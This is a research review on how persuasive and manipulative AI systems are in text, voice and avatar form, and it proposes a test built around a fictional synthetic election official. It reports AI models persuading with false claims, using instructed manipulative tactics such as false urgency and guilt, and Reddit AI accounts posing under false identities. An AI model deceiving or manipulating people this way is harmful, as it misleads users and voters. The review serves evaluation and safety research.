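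The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them to use one of eight strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

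Kobi Hackenburg also led *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, showing them what the AI would have said in their place. They also tested an AI that was limited to roughly the reply length and writing speed of a debater.

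| | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unrestricted | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 13.9 |
| AI, slowed down | 55 | 92 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 9.7 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 8.3 |

The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive (95% confidence interval for the difference: −1.7 to 1.6 points). Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. People who talked with the slowed-down AI thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, though they found it more human.

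The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. It predicts very well which groups were more persuasive, but the slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. (The table's claim counts for debaters are estimated from a reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching.) Debaters may have chosen their few points more carefully, or something else in their messages may have persuaded people.

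Text alone can also mislead people. In the same experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### What speaking costs a persuader

Speech could put an AI at a disadvantage if it persuades by supplying information quickly. At a typical speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes to say. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which would take nearly 13 minutes to say. The text conversations lasted about 14 minutes, including the time people spent reading and typing.

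Suppose a voter and an AI each speak for half of a 14-minute phone call. The AI says about 1,050 words. If it makes claims at the same rate per word as the unrestricted AI did in text, it makes about 20 instead of 37. In the text experiments, going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the shift in opinion by 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as it roughly did there, going from 37 to 20 would reduce the shift by a little over 2 points. To match text, speech would have to add those 2 points in some other way.

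A spoken AI could avoid some of this loss by being concise. The slowed-down AI made a claim about every 29 words, compared with every 52 for the unrestricted one. At one claim per 29 words, 1,050 spoken words would contain about 36 claims. But listeners can't reread what they missed, and Chaiken and Eagly found that people understood a difficult message better in writing than on tape.

Speech would also speed up the human persuaders. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and they would talk more than four times as fast. An AI on the phone might therefore lose much of its lead over human experts, even if it remained very persuasive.

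These drawbacks of speech matter for an AI that argues about immigration or taxes, but much less for one that gives voters a false polling-station address, which takes a few seconds to say. That AI needs voters to believe only one claim, and a convincing voice could matter more there than the number of supporting facts.

### Tests of AI voices

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a 2024 safety report, describes an early test of how well a talking AI persuades. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race listened to a recorded clip of the AI or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured the change in their hypothetical party preferences. The AI's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, the AI's effects had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for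 clips.

Each percentage has a different human baseline, so they don't show that the AI's clips were more persuasive than its conversations. If a human conversation shifted preferences by 10 points and a human clip by 6, the AI's conversation would shift them by 6.5 and its clip by 4.7. OpenAI also rated GPT-4o's voice as a lower persuasion risk than its text, but it tested the two in different ways, which could explain the different ratings. In the text test, it compared how much AI-written articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions with how much professionally written articles did. The results are also out of date as a comparison between AI and humans, since newer models are more persuasive than expert humans in text.

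*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, in both text and audio. The model argued against each participant's initial leaning on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and participants rated their belief after each of its messages. In the audio group, 24 people could talk to the model and hear its replies. Their beliefs moved significantly further in the model's direction than those of a control group that discussed something unrelated. The reported totals imply that the control group had only nine people.

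This shows that a speaking AI can persuade, but not that it persuades better than a writing one. Moore and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between the 24 people in the audio group and the 32 in the standard text group. Groups that small would reliably reveal only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation, so any advantage over text might have come from both hearing and reading each argument.

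#### The same arguments in a man's or a woman's voice

*The Sound of Persuasion* reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,300 people talked by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave them a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Overall, the two kinds of voice were equally persuasive. Only the female-sounding voices became less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes.

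That penalty is a kind of mismatch effect, since the same voice did worse with one position than with another. It resembles the results of the studies of half-human speakers, where matching seemed only to avoid the harm done by a mismatch. But here the position conflicted with the listener's idea of what women think, while the voice suited the words just as well in timing, emotion and apparent source. The experiment also had no text version, so it doesn't show whether a voice helped at all.

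Men and women often argue in different ways, which complicates studies of human persuaders. Giving a male-sounding and a female-sounding agent the same prompt removes that difficulty, but their conversations can still differ. If people interrupt the female-sounding agent more often, for example, it will end up saying different things. Every live test of a voice or a face has this problem, because the channel can change what both sides say.

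#### Voices that sound like the listener

A voice can also gain trust by resembling the listener's own. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray tested this with an investment game, in which a player decides how much to entrust to a partner who may give some back. The partner was an AI that spoke either in a clone of the player's voice or, according to a Jotwell review, in a random one. Players trusted the AI significantly more when it used their own voice. Telling them that their partner was an AI did not detectably reduce the effect, and higher-quality audio increased it. Players seem to have trusted the cloned voice more partly because they felt the partner was similar to them.

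Resembling the listener appears to help human speakers too. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) describes work by Kimberly Hyun, who used machine learning to compare the timbre of voices, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume. In more than 7,000 pitches on the television programme "Shark Tank", entrepreneurs who sounded more like the investors were more persuasive. Crowdfunding campaigns similarly raised more money when the speaker's voice was close to the average for the target audience. Entrepreneurs and investors who sound alike may also share a background, so we can't tell from the television data whether the voice was the cause. In four experiments with advertisements, listeners also trusted similar voices more, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

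This kind of fit is useful to a deceiver because it can work through voice alone. Cloning software needs only a few seconds of speech, which a voter may supply by answering the phone. The call could then gain trust without showing a face or matching the voice more closely to the words.

Adding a face may even make a voice less persuasive. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rate a virtual character more like a real person they know when it speaks in that person's cloned voice rather than an unfamiliar one. Among 17 students who heard their lecturer's voice, the ratings were closer for likability and agreeableness. Among 65 people who heard an online creator they followed, they were closer only for extraversion, and not for trust. Kuch and colleagues did not correct for testing many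 traits, so even these few effects may be due to chance.

Participants often commented on the character's stiff, artificial face, and a few said that its voice and appearance didn't match. Kuch and colleagues suggest that giving a visible character a familiar voice draws attention to such mismatches. They cite earlier work in which familiar voices heard without a face stayed persuasive despite technical flaws. But their own studies used short recorded clips and had no version without a face, so the idea remains untested.

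### Talking avatars against a text chatbot

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a talking AI can persuade better than a typing one. In this MIT Media Lab experiment with 576 Americans, most participants spent at least five minutes discussing sustainable shopping with an AI. Four groups talked aloud, each with a different avatar: a beluga whale, an imitation of the activist Greta Thunberg, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed ordinary woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and a sixth had no conversation. Each group had 94 to 100 people.

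Before and after, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging and counted as the sustainable choice, so participants could score from zero to four. The advantage over the chatbot shown in the table is adjusted for participants' starting scores and personal characteristics.

| | Rise in sustainable choices | Advantage over the text chatbot | Credibility of the AI (1–7) |
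|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.51 | 5.32 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.60 | 4.74 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary woman | 0.94 | 0.40 | 4.69 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | – | 4.69 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – |

All four avatars did significantly better than the chatbot, and the differences among them could be due to chance. The avatar of an ordinary woman is the fairest comparison, because it and the chatbot had similar instructions and the same facts, and neither was presented as a famous person. It led people to make an average of 0.40 more sustainable choices than the chatbot did (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or one extra choice for every two or three people.

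People who had no conversation also made more sustainable choices the second time, probably because the task itself had made them think about packaging. The text chatbot added practically nothing to that (0.002 choices), which is surprising given how persuasive AI has been in text elsewhere. This is probably because the chatbot did little to persuade people. It could bring up a comparison of refills and ordinary packaging once, and otherwise gave figures only if people asked. An automated analysis found that most of its messages invited people to reflect, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues got the best results by having the AI supply facts. The experiment therefore shows that an avatar can outperform a mild text chatbot, but not whether it would outperform one that argued as forcefully as possible.

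#### Where the advantage came from

Unlike the chatbot, the avatar had a picture and a synthetic voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say their design can't separate the effects of these differences. Speaking might matter even if the AI's voice and picture don't, because someone who says aloud that they will buy refills may feel more committed than someone who types it. The AI's words may also have differed. According to the automated analysis, the ordinary woman used personal testimony in about 10% of passages and the chatbot in 2%, but nobody checked that analysis against human judgments.

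Greater credibility doesn't seem to explain the result. People rated the ordinary woman and the chatbot as equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7, and almost equally trustworthy (4.62 and 4.57). A talking avatar can apparently change what people choose without making them trust it more, so trust ratings may be an unreliable measure of persuasion. However, people may have understood "trustworthy" differently for a woman with a face than for a text box.

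Precise lip movements can't be the reason either, because the system showed still pictures, stylised to avoid the eeriness of an almost human face. The whale is an extreme case, since no real whale speaks English, yet it did about as well as the human figures. Viewers may accept a talking whale as they accept talking robots in films. The whale also described the damage to its home in the first person, and the appeal of that account could have made up for any persuasiveness lost by pairing a whale with English speech.

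#### Limits of the effect

The avatars changed product choices much more than they changed anything else. None of them made people significantly more willing to donate to a climate cause, share information about the climate or support climate policies. On a questionnaire about green attitudes, people who talked with the ordinary woman scored only 0.11 points out of 7 higher than people who used the chatbot, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29. The product-choice task was close to the topic of the conversation people had just had, and nobody bought anything. People who had talked with an avatar may simply have had a clearer idea of which answer the researchers wanted.

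About two months later, 287 participants took a similar test. Only the whale group still made significantly more sustainable choices than the group without a conversation. Some participants had talked with their assigned AI again in the meantime, so this doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. Participants assigned to the ordinary woman still made about 0.3 more sustainable choices on average than those assigned to the chatbot, but with around 50 people left in each group, that estimate is too imprecise to show a lasting advantage.

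### Talking with an older version of oneself

Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, separated the channels more finely and found no clear advantage for any of them. Their system uses a questionnaire about the user's life and hopes to simulate that person 30 years from now. The researchers divided 92 people into four groups of 23. One group typed to their future self while looking at an artificially aged portrait of themselves. Another saw the same kind of portrait but talked with a clone of their own voice. In the avatar group, the portrait's face and lips also moved in sync with the cloned voice. The control group talked with a neutral, unpersonalised voice.

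The main outcome was future self-continuity, meaning how connected people feel to the person they will become. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the control group at the end, after adjusting for starting scores.

| | Future self-continuity | Vividness of the future self |
|---|---|---|
| Text and portrait | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Voice and portrait | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Voice and moving portrait | 0.74 | 1.08 |

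All three versions did significantly better than the control but did not differ significantly from one another. People also gave them similar ratings for trust and persuasiveness. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that a compelling, personal conversation matters more than its form, and that designers can often do without an expensive avatar.

The evidence that the versions work equally well is weak, because a study with 23 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Judging by the reported standard errors, the moving portrait could have raised or lowered future self-continuity by about 0.4 points compared with the still one. A gain of that size would be two thirds of the text version's effect. Moreover, the study measured a feeling about oneself, and people may respond differently when a stranger makes a factual claim.

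The channel did seem to change what people talked about. About 53% of messages in the text conversations concerned careers and business. In the voice and avatar conversations, people spent more time on the meaning of life and their hopes for the future. A talking AI might therefore affect some beliefs more than others because of the topics that come up, even if its voice and face add no credibility.

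### Reconciling the two experiments

The avatars at MIT outperformed a text chatbot, while those in *Future You* did not detectably do so. The groups in *Future You* may have been too small, since an effect like the one at MIT could easily go undetected among 23 people. The difference may also be due to the text versions. The text conversation in *Future You* was personal and effective on its own, which left less for a voice to add, whereas the MIT chatbot had almost no effect.

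A third possible explanation is the portrait. People who typed in *Future You* could see whom they were talking to, while those who typed at MIT had no picture. If seeing a speaker is what helps, an avatar should outperform plain text but not text with a portrait, as the two experiments found. Adding a chatbot with a still picture and no voice to the MIT experiment would have tested this.

Other results are also mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a virtual-reality experiment in which giving an AI a body made it feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. They also note that reviews of embodied agents (conversational AI with a visible body or face) do not find an advantage across all tasks. The safest conclusion is that adding a voice and a face to a conversational AI sometimes increases its influence on a simple choice. There is no good evidence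 yet that it does so for beliefs in general, or that it increases influence as much as better arguments do.

### Whether any of these studies varied agreement

The ordinary woman's advantage over the text chatbot can't tell us whether the fit between voice and picture contributed anything, and the same is true of other comparisons of text with video. *Future You* comes closer to isolating fit, because its voice and avatar groups both had a cloned voice and an aged portrait. But only the avatar's face moved, so movement itself could explain a difference between the two groups. To isolate fit, Albrecht and colleagues would have needed another moving face whose lips or expressions didn't match the voice.

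None of the experiments with live AI conversations covered here kept the text, voice and face and changed only how well they agreed. The phone experiment varied whether a voice suited a political position, but it included no face, and the mismatch depended on stereotypes about women. Whether agreement makes a live AI more persuasive is therefore still an open question.

The experiments with a voice or a face also omit most of what distinguishes deception. Participants in the MIT study knew that the famous figures were simulations, and the AI gave them real facts about packaging. Moore and colleagues used debatable opinions rather than checkable claims. A voter on a video call with the synthetic election official might think the official is human, and has a practical reason to want the right address. A convincing face and a likable manner could make the official more persuasive, as they can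 in recorded video. But a text chatbot that answers every question with specific, false details may already be persuasive enough without a face or voice.

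## How to test for manipulation beyond text

An experiment could settle whether agreement between text, voice and face makes a live AI more persuasive, and tests of text chatbots already use most of the methods it would need.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published the test that Google DeepMind had used on its model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants only turned over information cards, which favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued towards a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose a riskier investment. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in about half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or make things up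 in the rest.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its success. Propensity is how often its replies contain at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. Efficacy is how much more likely people who used the model were to change their minds or act than people who only saw the cards. They measured action by asking people, for example, to sign a petition or give up part of a $3 bonus to support a cause.

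In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had told the model to use them, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. But the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to act. In finance and health, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures of belief. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on outsiders were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

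A test that only counts tactics could therefore rank models wrongly, while one that only measures success would miss failed attempts. Success also varied by topic and country. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. If results don't carry over from one topic or country to another, there is little reason to assume they carry over from text to speech. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and suggest that future research study audio and video. OpenAI's earlier test of GPT-4o included speech, but it compared the AI with human speakers, not with the same script in text.

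### Company policies and EU rules

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company is concerned about models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. That definition covers any channel but doesn't require testing voice or video. The current version dates from April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

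Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models. Mentioning manipulation is a weaker commitment than promising to test for it.

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act bans using AI for subliminal techniques or to exploit people's vulnerabilities when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but it doesn't require anyone to test for manipulation. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Article 55 does not specify text, voice or video.

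Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which includes a safety chapter. Akbulut and colleagues list this code among the rules that cover harmful manipulation. Signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can rule out the risk. Text-only tests of a model that speaks may therefore become harder to defend as better tests appear.

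The chapter applies to providers of models, not of complete AI systems. A synthetic election official may combine a language model, a voice and an animated face from three different companies. The language model's provider might test only the words, and perhaps nobody would test how persuasive the combined official is.

### What benchmarks and transcripts miss

Many developers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a computer can run and score without human participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe several that test for dishonest or manipulative replies, and others in which the model talks with a simulated user. Simulated users can give misleading results. When the researchers generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people.

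Other benchmarks reverse the roles and measure how easily a model can be talked out of a correct answer or a rule. They are useful to developers who worry about users doing this, but they can't show how a warm voice or a delayed sound affects a person. A model that accepts only text receives neither, and one that takes in sound and video may still react differently from a human viewer.

Grading transcripts also misses manipulation carried only by the voice or face. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to mark any of the eight tactics in each reply, after checking its accuracy against human judgments. This works for a text chat because the log contains everything the participant saw. Suppose, however, that the synthetic official says "The office closes at noon" once calmly and once in an alarmed voice with wide eyes. The alarmed version may create false urgency, but the two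 transcripts are identical and get the same score. If every channel used the same script, a transcript-based grader would find the same amount of manipulation in text, voice and video.

Human raters could judge the words, the voice and the silent face separately, and then the complete clip. For the voice, researchers can make the words unintelligible and leave only the tone, as DePaulo and colleagues did in 1978. An automatic grader for sound and video might eventually replace these raters, but researchers would have to check it against people's judgments of tone and expression, even if it were accurate on text.

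### Building the experiment

Researchers can set the test in an imaginary town, since they shouldn't tell real voters that their polling station has moved. Participants have to submit a form. They read a notice with some background about the town, and an official then tells them which of two offices accepts the form. The official makes several such claims, half of them true. The notice should make some of the false claims less plausible, because otherwise participants could only guess from the official's manner which claims are true.

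Every participant gets the same script, in one of these versions:

| Version | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text | – | – |
| Voice | Text | Hearing the message instead of reading it |
| Voice and matching face | Voice | Adding a face, including any effect of fit |
| Voice and face, sound delayed | Voice and matching face | The cost of bad timing |
| Voice and face, emotions mismatched | Voice and face with matching emotions | The effect of emotional fit |

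To test emotional mismatch, an actor records the script in a calm voice and a worried one, and a generator produces a calm face and a worried one. The script should suit either mood, so that only the face and voice can clash. Pairing each voice with each face gives two matching and two mismatching combinations, which researchers can compare to calculate the effect of agreement.

The delayed version needs more care because a delay can annoy viewers or suggest tampering. Researchers could add a version with good timing but a grainy picture that viewers in a pilot study find as annoying as the delay. If the delay reduces belief more than the grainy picture does, annoyance is probably not the whole reason. Testing several lengths of delay would also be better than testing one, because it would help show whether good timing increases belief or only avoids the loss of belief that a delay causes.

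#### Keeping everything else the same

Giving every group the same script keeps the number of claims equal, but not how long people spend on them. A 150-word announcement takes about a minute to say, and many people would read it faster or go back to reread a sentence. One text group should therefore see the words appear at the pace of the speech, with no way to go back. A second text group can read freely, as people normally do. The difference between the two groups shows how much the reader's control over pace matters.

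Disclosure also has to be the same across conditions, because people react differently to a speaker they believe is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were chatting with another participant and others with an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Labels seem to matter less on written messages. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in a study of over 1,500 Americans, policy messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

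Persuasion also depends on what people know about the speaker's aims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, just before the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive.

If participants aren't told that the speaker is an AI, some viewers will notice that the face is synthetic, while readers of the text may assume that a person wrote it. The comparison would then mix the effect of the channel with the effect of knowing that the speaker is an AI. The simplest solution is to tell everyone at the start. A deceiver wouldn't do that, so researchers should also run a second round in which they tell nobody and record who becomes suspicious.

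#### What to measure

Participants rate how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after hearing it. Researchers should analyse the change in ratings in both percentage points and log odds, because two independent signals can look like an agreement effect when only percentages are used. Discernment is the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones.

To measure behaviour, researchers have participants choose an office and pay them a bonus if it is the right one. Participants can also give up a few cents of the bonus to check the town's records. Someone who rates a claim at 80 but pays to check it is less convinced than you would think from the rating alone.

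Questions about suspicion should come last, starting with an open one about what participants noticed. Asking earlier whether the official seemed fake would suggest the idea to them.

Finally, participants should answer the belief questions again some weeks later, because persuasion can fade quickly. The effects of GPT-4o's speech on political preferences had almost disappeared after one week. Follow-ups in this field are often short, and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes two-week follow-ups as typical of earlier interventions.

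#### Moving to live conversation

Scripts can't answer people's questions as conversational AI does, so a second experiment should let participants ask them. The same language model can write every reply, which participants then read, hear, or watch a face speak. The model shouldn't receive any information about which version a participant has, because that might change its wording. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used this safeguard by never sending the server any information about a participant's group.

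All participants should also reply the same way, either by speaking or by typing, unlike those in the MIT avatar experiment. Even with these controls, people may ask an AI with a face different questions than they ask a text-only one, so researchers should count the words and claims in each conversation and set a maximum for both.

### How many people the experiment needs

Sample size depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. If d is the effect in standard deviations (SD), the number of people in each group is

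n = k × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The factor k is the number of group averages in the comparison, because each average adds its own random error. Comparing the delayed version with the normal one involves two averages, so k is 2. For an effect of 0.25 SD, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0625, or about 250 people per group and 500 in all.

The agreement effect is the effect of the calm voice with the calm face, minus its effect with the worried face. Each of these effects is a difference between two group averages, so the comparison uses four averages and k is 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.25 SD takes about 500 people in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in all.

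| Effect to detect | Difference between two groups, total | Interaction in a two-by-two design, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 125 | 500 |
| 0.25 SD | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 SD | 3,100 | 12,500 |

The interaction is easy to confuse with the average gap between matching and mismatching pairs. The interaction is the difference between two differences, and the gap is half that size. An interaction of 0.25 SD therefore means that matching pairs score only 0.125 SD higher on average. If the gap itself is 0.25 SD, the interaction is 0.5 SD, which a study can detect with only 500 people.

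Even 2,000 people may be too few. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, genuine political videos changed attitudes by only about 0.1 SD more than transcripts did, so the effect of agreement alone may well be smaller than 0.25 SD. A null result would still be informative. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.17 SD on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would make an agreement effect larger than about 0.17 SD unlikely.

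A study needs fewer participants if each person judges several claims. If everyone judges eight claims in one version, and the correlation between a person's ratings of any two claims is 0.3, the variance of a person's average rating is (1 + 7 × 0.3) / 8, or 39% of the variance of a single rating. A study that would have needed 2,000 participants then needs about 780. Each person should still see only one version, because people who can compare a good video with a faulty one may judge the faulty one more harshly. Researchers should also use a few dozen speakers, because adding participants can't correct for the effect of one unusual face.

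Testing whether agreement helps false claims more than true ones adds the claim's truth as a factor in the experiment. If each person judged only one claim, either true or false, detecting an interaction of 0.25 SD would take about 8,000 people. The proposed design needs far fewer because every participant hears both true and false claims.

### Consent and debriefing

People can't give fully informed consent to a specific lie, because describing it in advance would spoil the test. They can agree to a study in which some of the information may be false, and learn afterwards which parts were. Even this general notice could change the results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings people read before talking with an AI offered some protection. If every group gets the same notice, the comparison is still fair, but the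 effects may be smaller than they would be for an unsuspecting voter.

Akbulut and colleagues avoided real harm by inventing the investment funds, food supplements and civic groups in their experiments. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a comprehension quiz. A study with a synthetic official should do the same and also invent the official. Researchers can't assume that a debriefing undoes every effect of a fake about a real person, since fact-checks did not repair the politicians' reputations in the 2026 deepfake experiments.

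Debriefing participants makes it harder to measure how long a deception's effect lasts. If they learn the truth at the end of the first session, a survey a month later mostly measures how well the correction worked. Waiting a month to correct a false claim about health or voting would be hard to justify. The delay is easier to defend if the false claim is an address in an invented town, because nobody can act on it in the meantime. Researchers would still need an ethics board's approval and a way to reach participants who drop out.

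Researchers in Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them, without the members' consent. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, the study stopped after an ethical backlash. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape victim, and seem to have changed minds more often than 98% of real users did. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic than most, since real manipulators won't follow ethical rules either. Experiments that exclude such false claims may therefore underestimate how persuasive a determined manipulator could be.

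### From the laboratory to real influence

Most studies measure what people think after a message and assume that behaviour follows. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested that assumption in April 2026 with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade them, in text conversations, to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The researchers counted a signature only if the person submitted their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in the other.

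The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first study, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. A strategy that combined all the methods added almost 24.

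With only 15 combinations, the correlation is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But researchers can't assume that a more convincing version of the official will also change people's behavior more. The gap between belief and action may be narrower for a simple factual lie. A voter who plans to vote and believes a false address has good reason to go there, whereas someone can support nuclear disarmament and not bother to sign a petition.

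Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion similarly makes people look at the message. Outside a study, people have to notice a message before it can change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that paper's estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI's advantage is therefore much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

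#### Missing evidence of AI persuasion

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared outside them. Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. At that rate, texting 100,000 people would start 1,700 conversations, and if one in ten of those changed a vote, the campaign would gain 170 votes. Tadepalli adds that the foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject attracted hardly any real audience.

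The election result is weak evidence because nobody knows what would have happened without the ads. If the ads had gained Republicans one point while other events cost the party five, Democrats would still have beaten the polls by four. Most of the persuasion experiments also test conversations with an AI rather than AI-generated ads. Reports on influence operations cover only the ones that investigators caught, and successful ones may be harder to find. The low reply rate is stronger evidence because it directly measures a step that experiments skip.

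A field experiment published after Tadepalli's essay supports the main argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD after a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

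Linch also thinks AI persuades less well in the real world than in experiments, but allows more for untapped ability, partly because of the Reddit accounts. However, people who post on r/ChangeMyView, unlike most voters, have asked for counterarguments.

None of this evidence rules out harm from a targeted factual lie. Tadepalli deliberately considers only political and social media persuasion, and Kalla studied an opinion on economic policy, which people can hold for many reasons. The fraudsters who targeted Arup had to deceive the employee only once, and polls or election results would never reveal a fraud of that kind. A false polling-station address would also work quickly or not at all.

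A test of voice and face should measure whether people choose to watch a message as well as whether they believe it, because outside an experiment they can ignore it. A face might have little effect on whether people believe a message but a large effect on whether they stop to watch it. Suppose 4% of people open the official's text message and 6% watch the video, and each version misleads a tenth of those who see it. The video then misleads 600 people in every 100,000 and the text 400, although the two are equally persuasive. An experiment that requires everyone to watch would not detect this difference. In a further version, researchers could place the invented official's messages in a simulated inbox among other items, let participants open whichever they like, and record who opens each one and what they believe afterwards.
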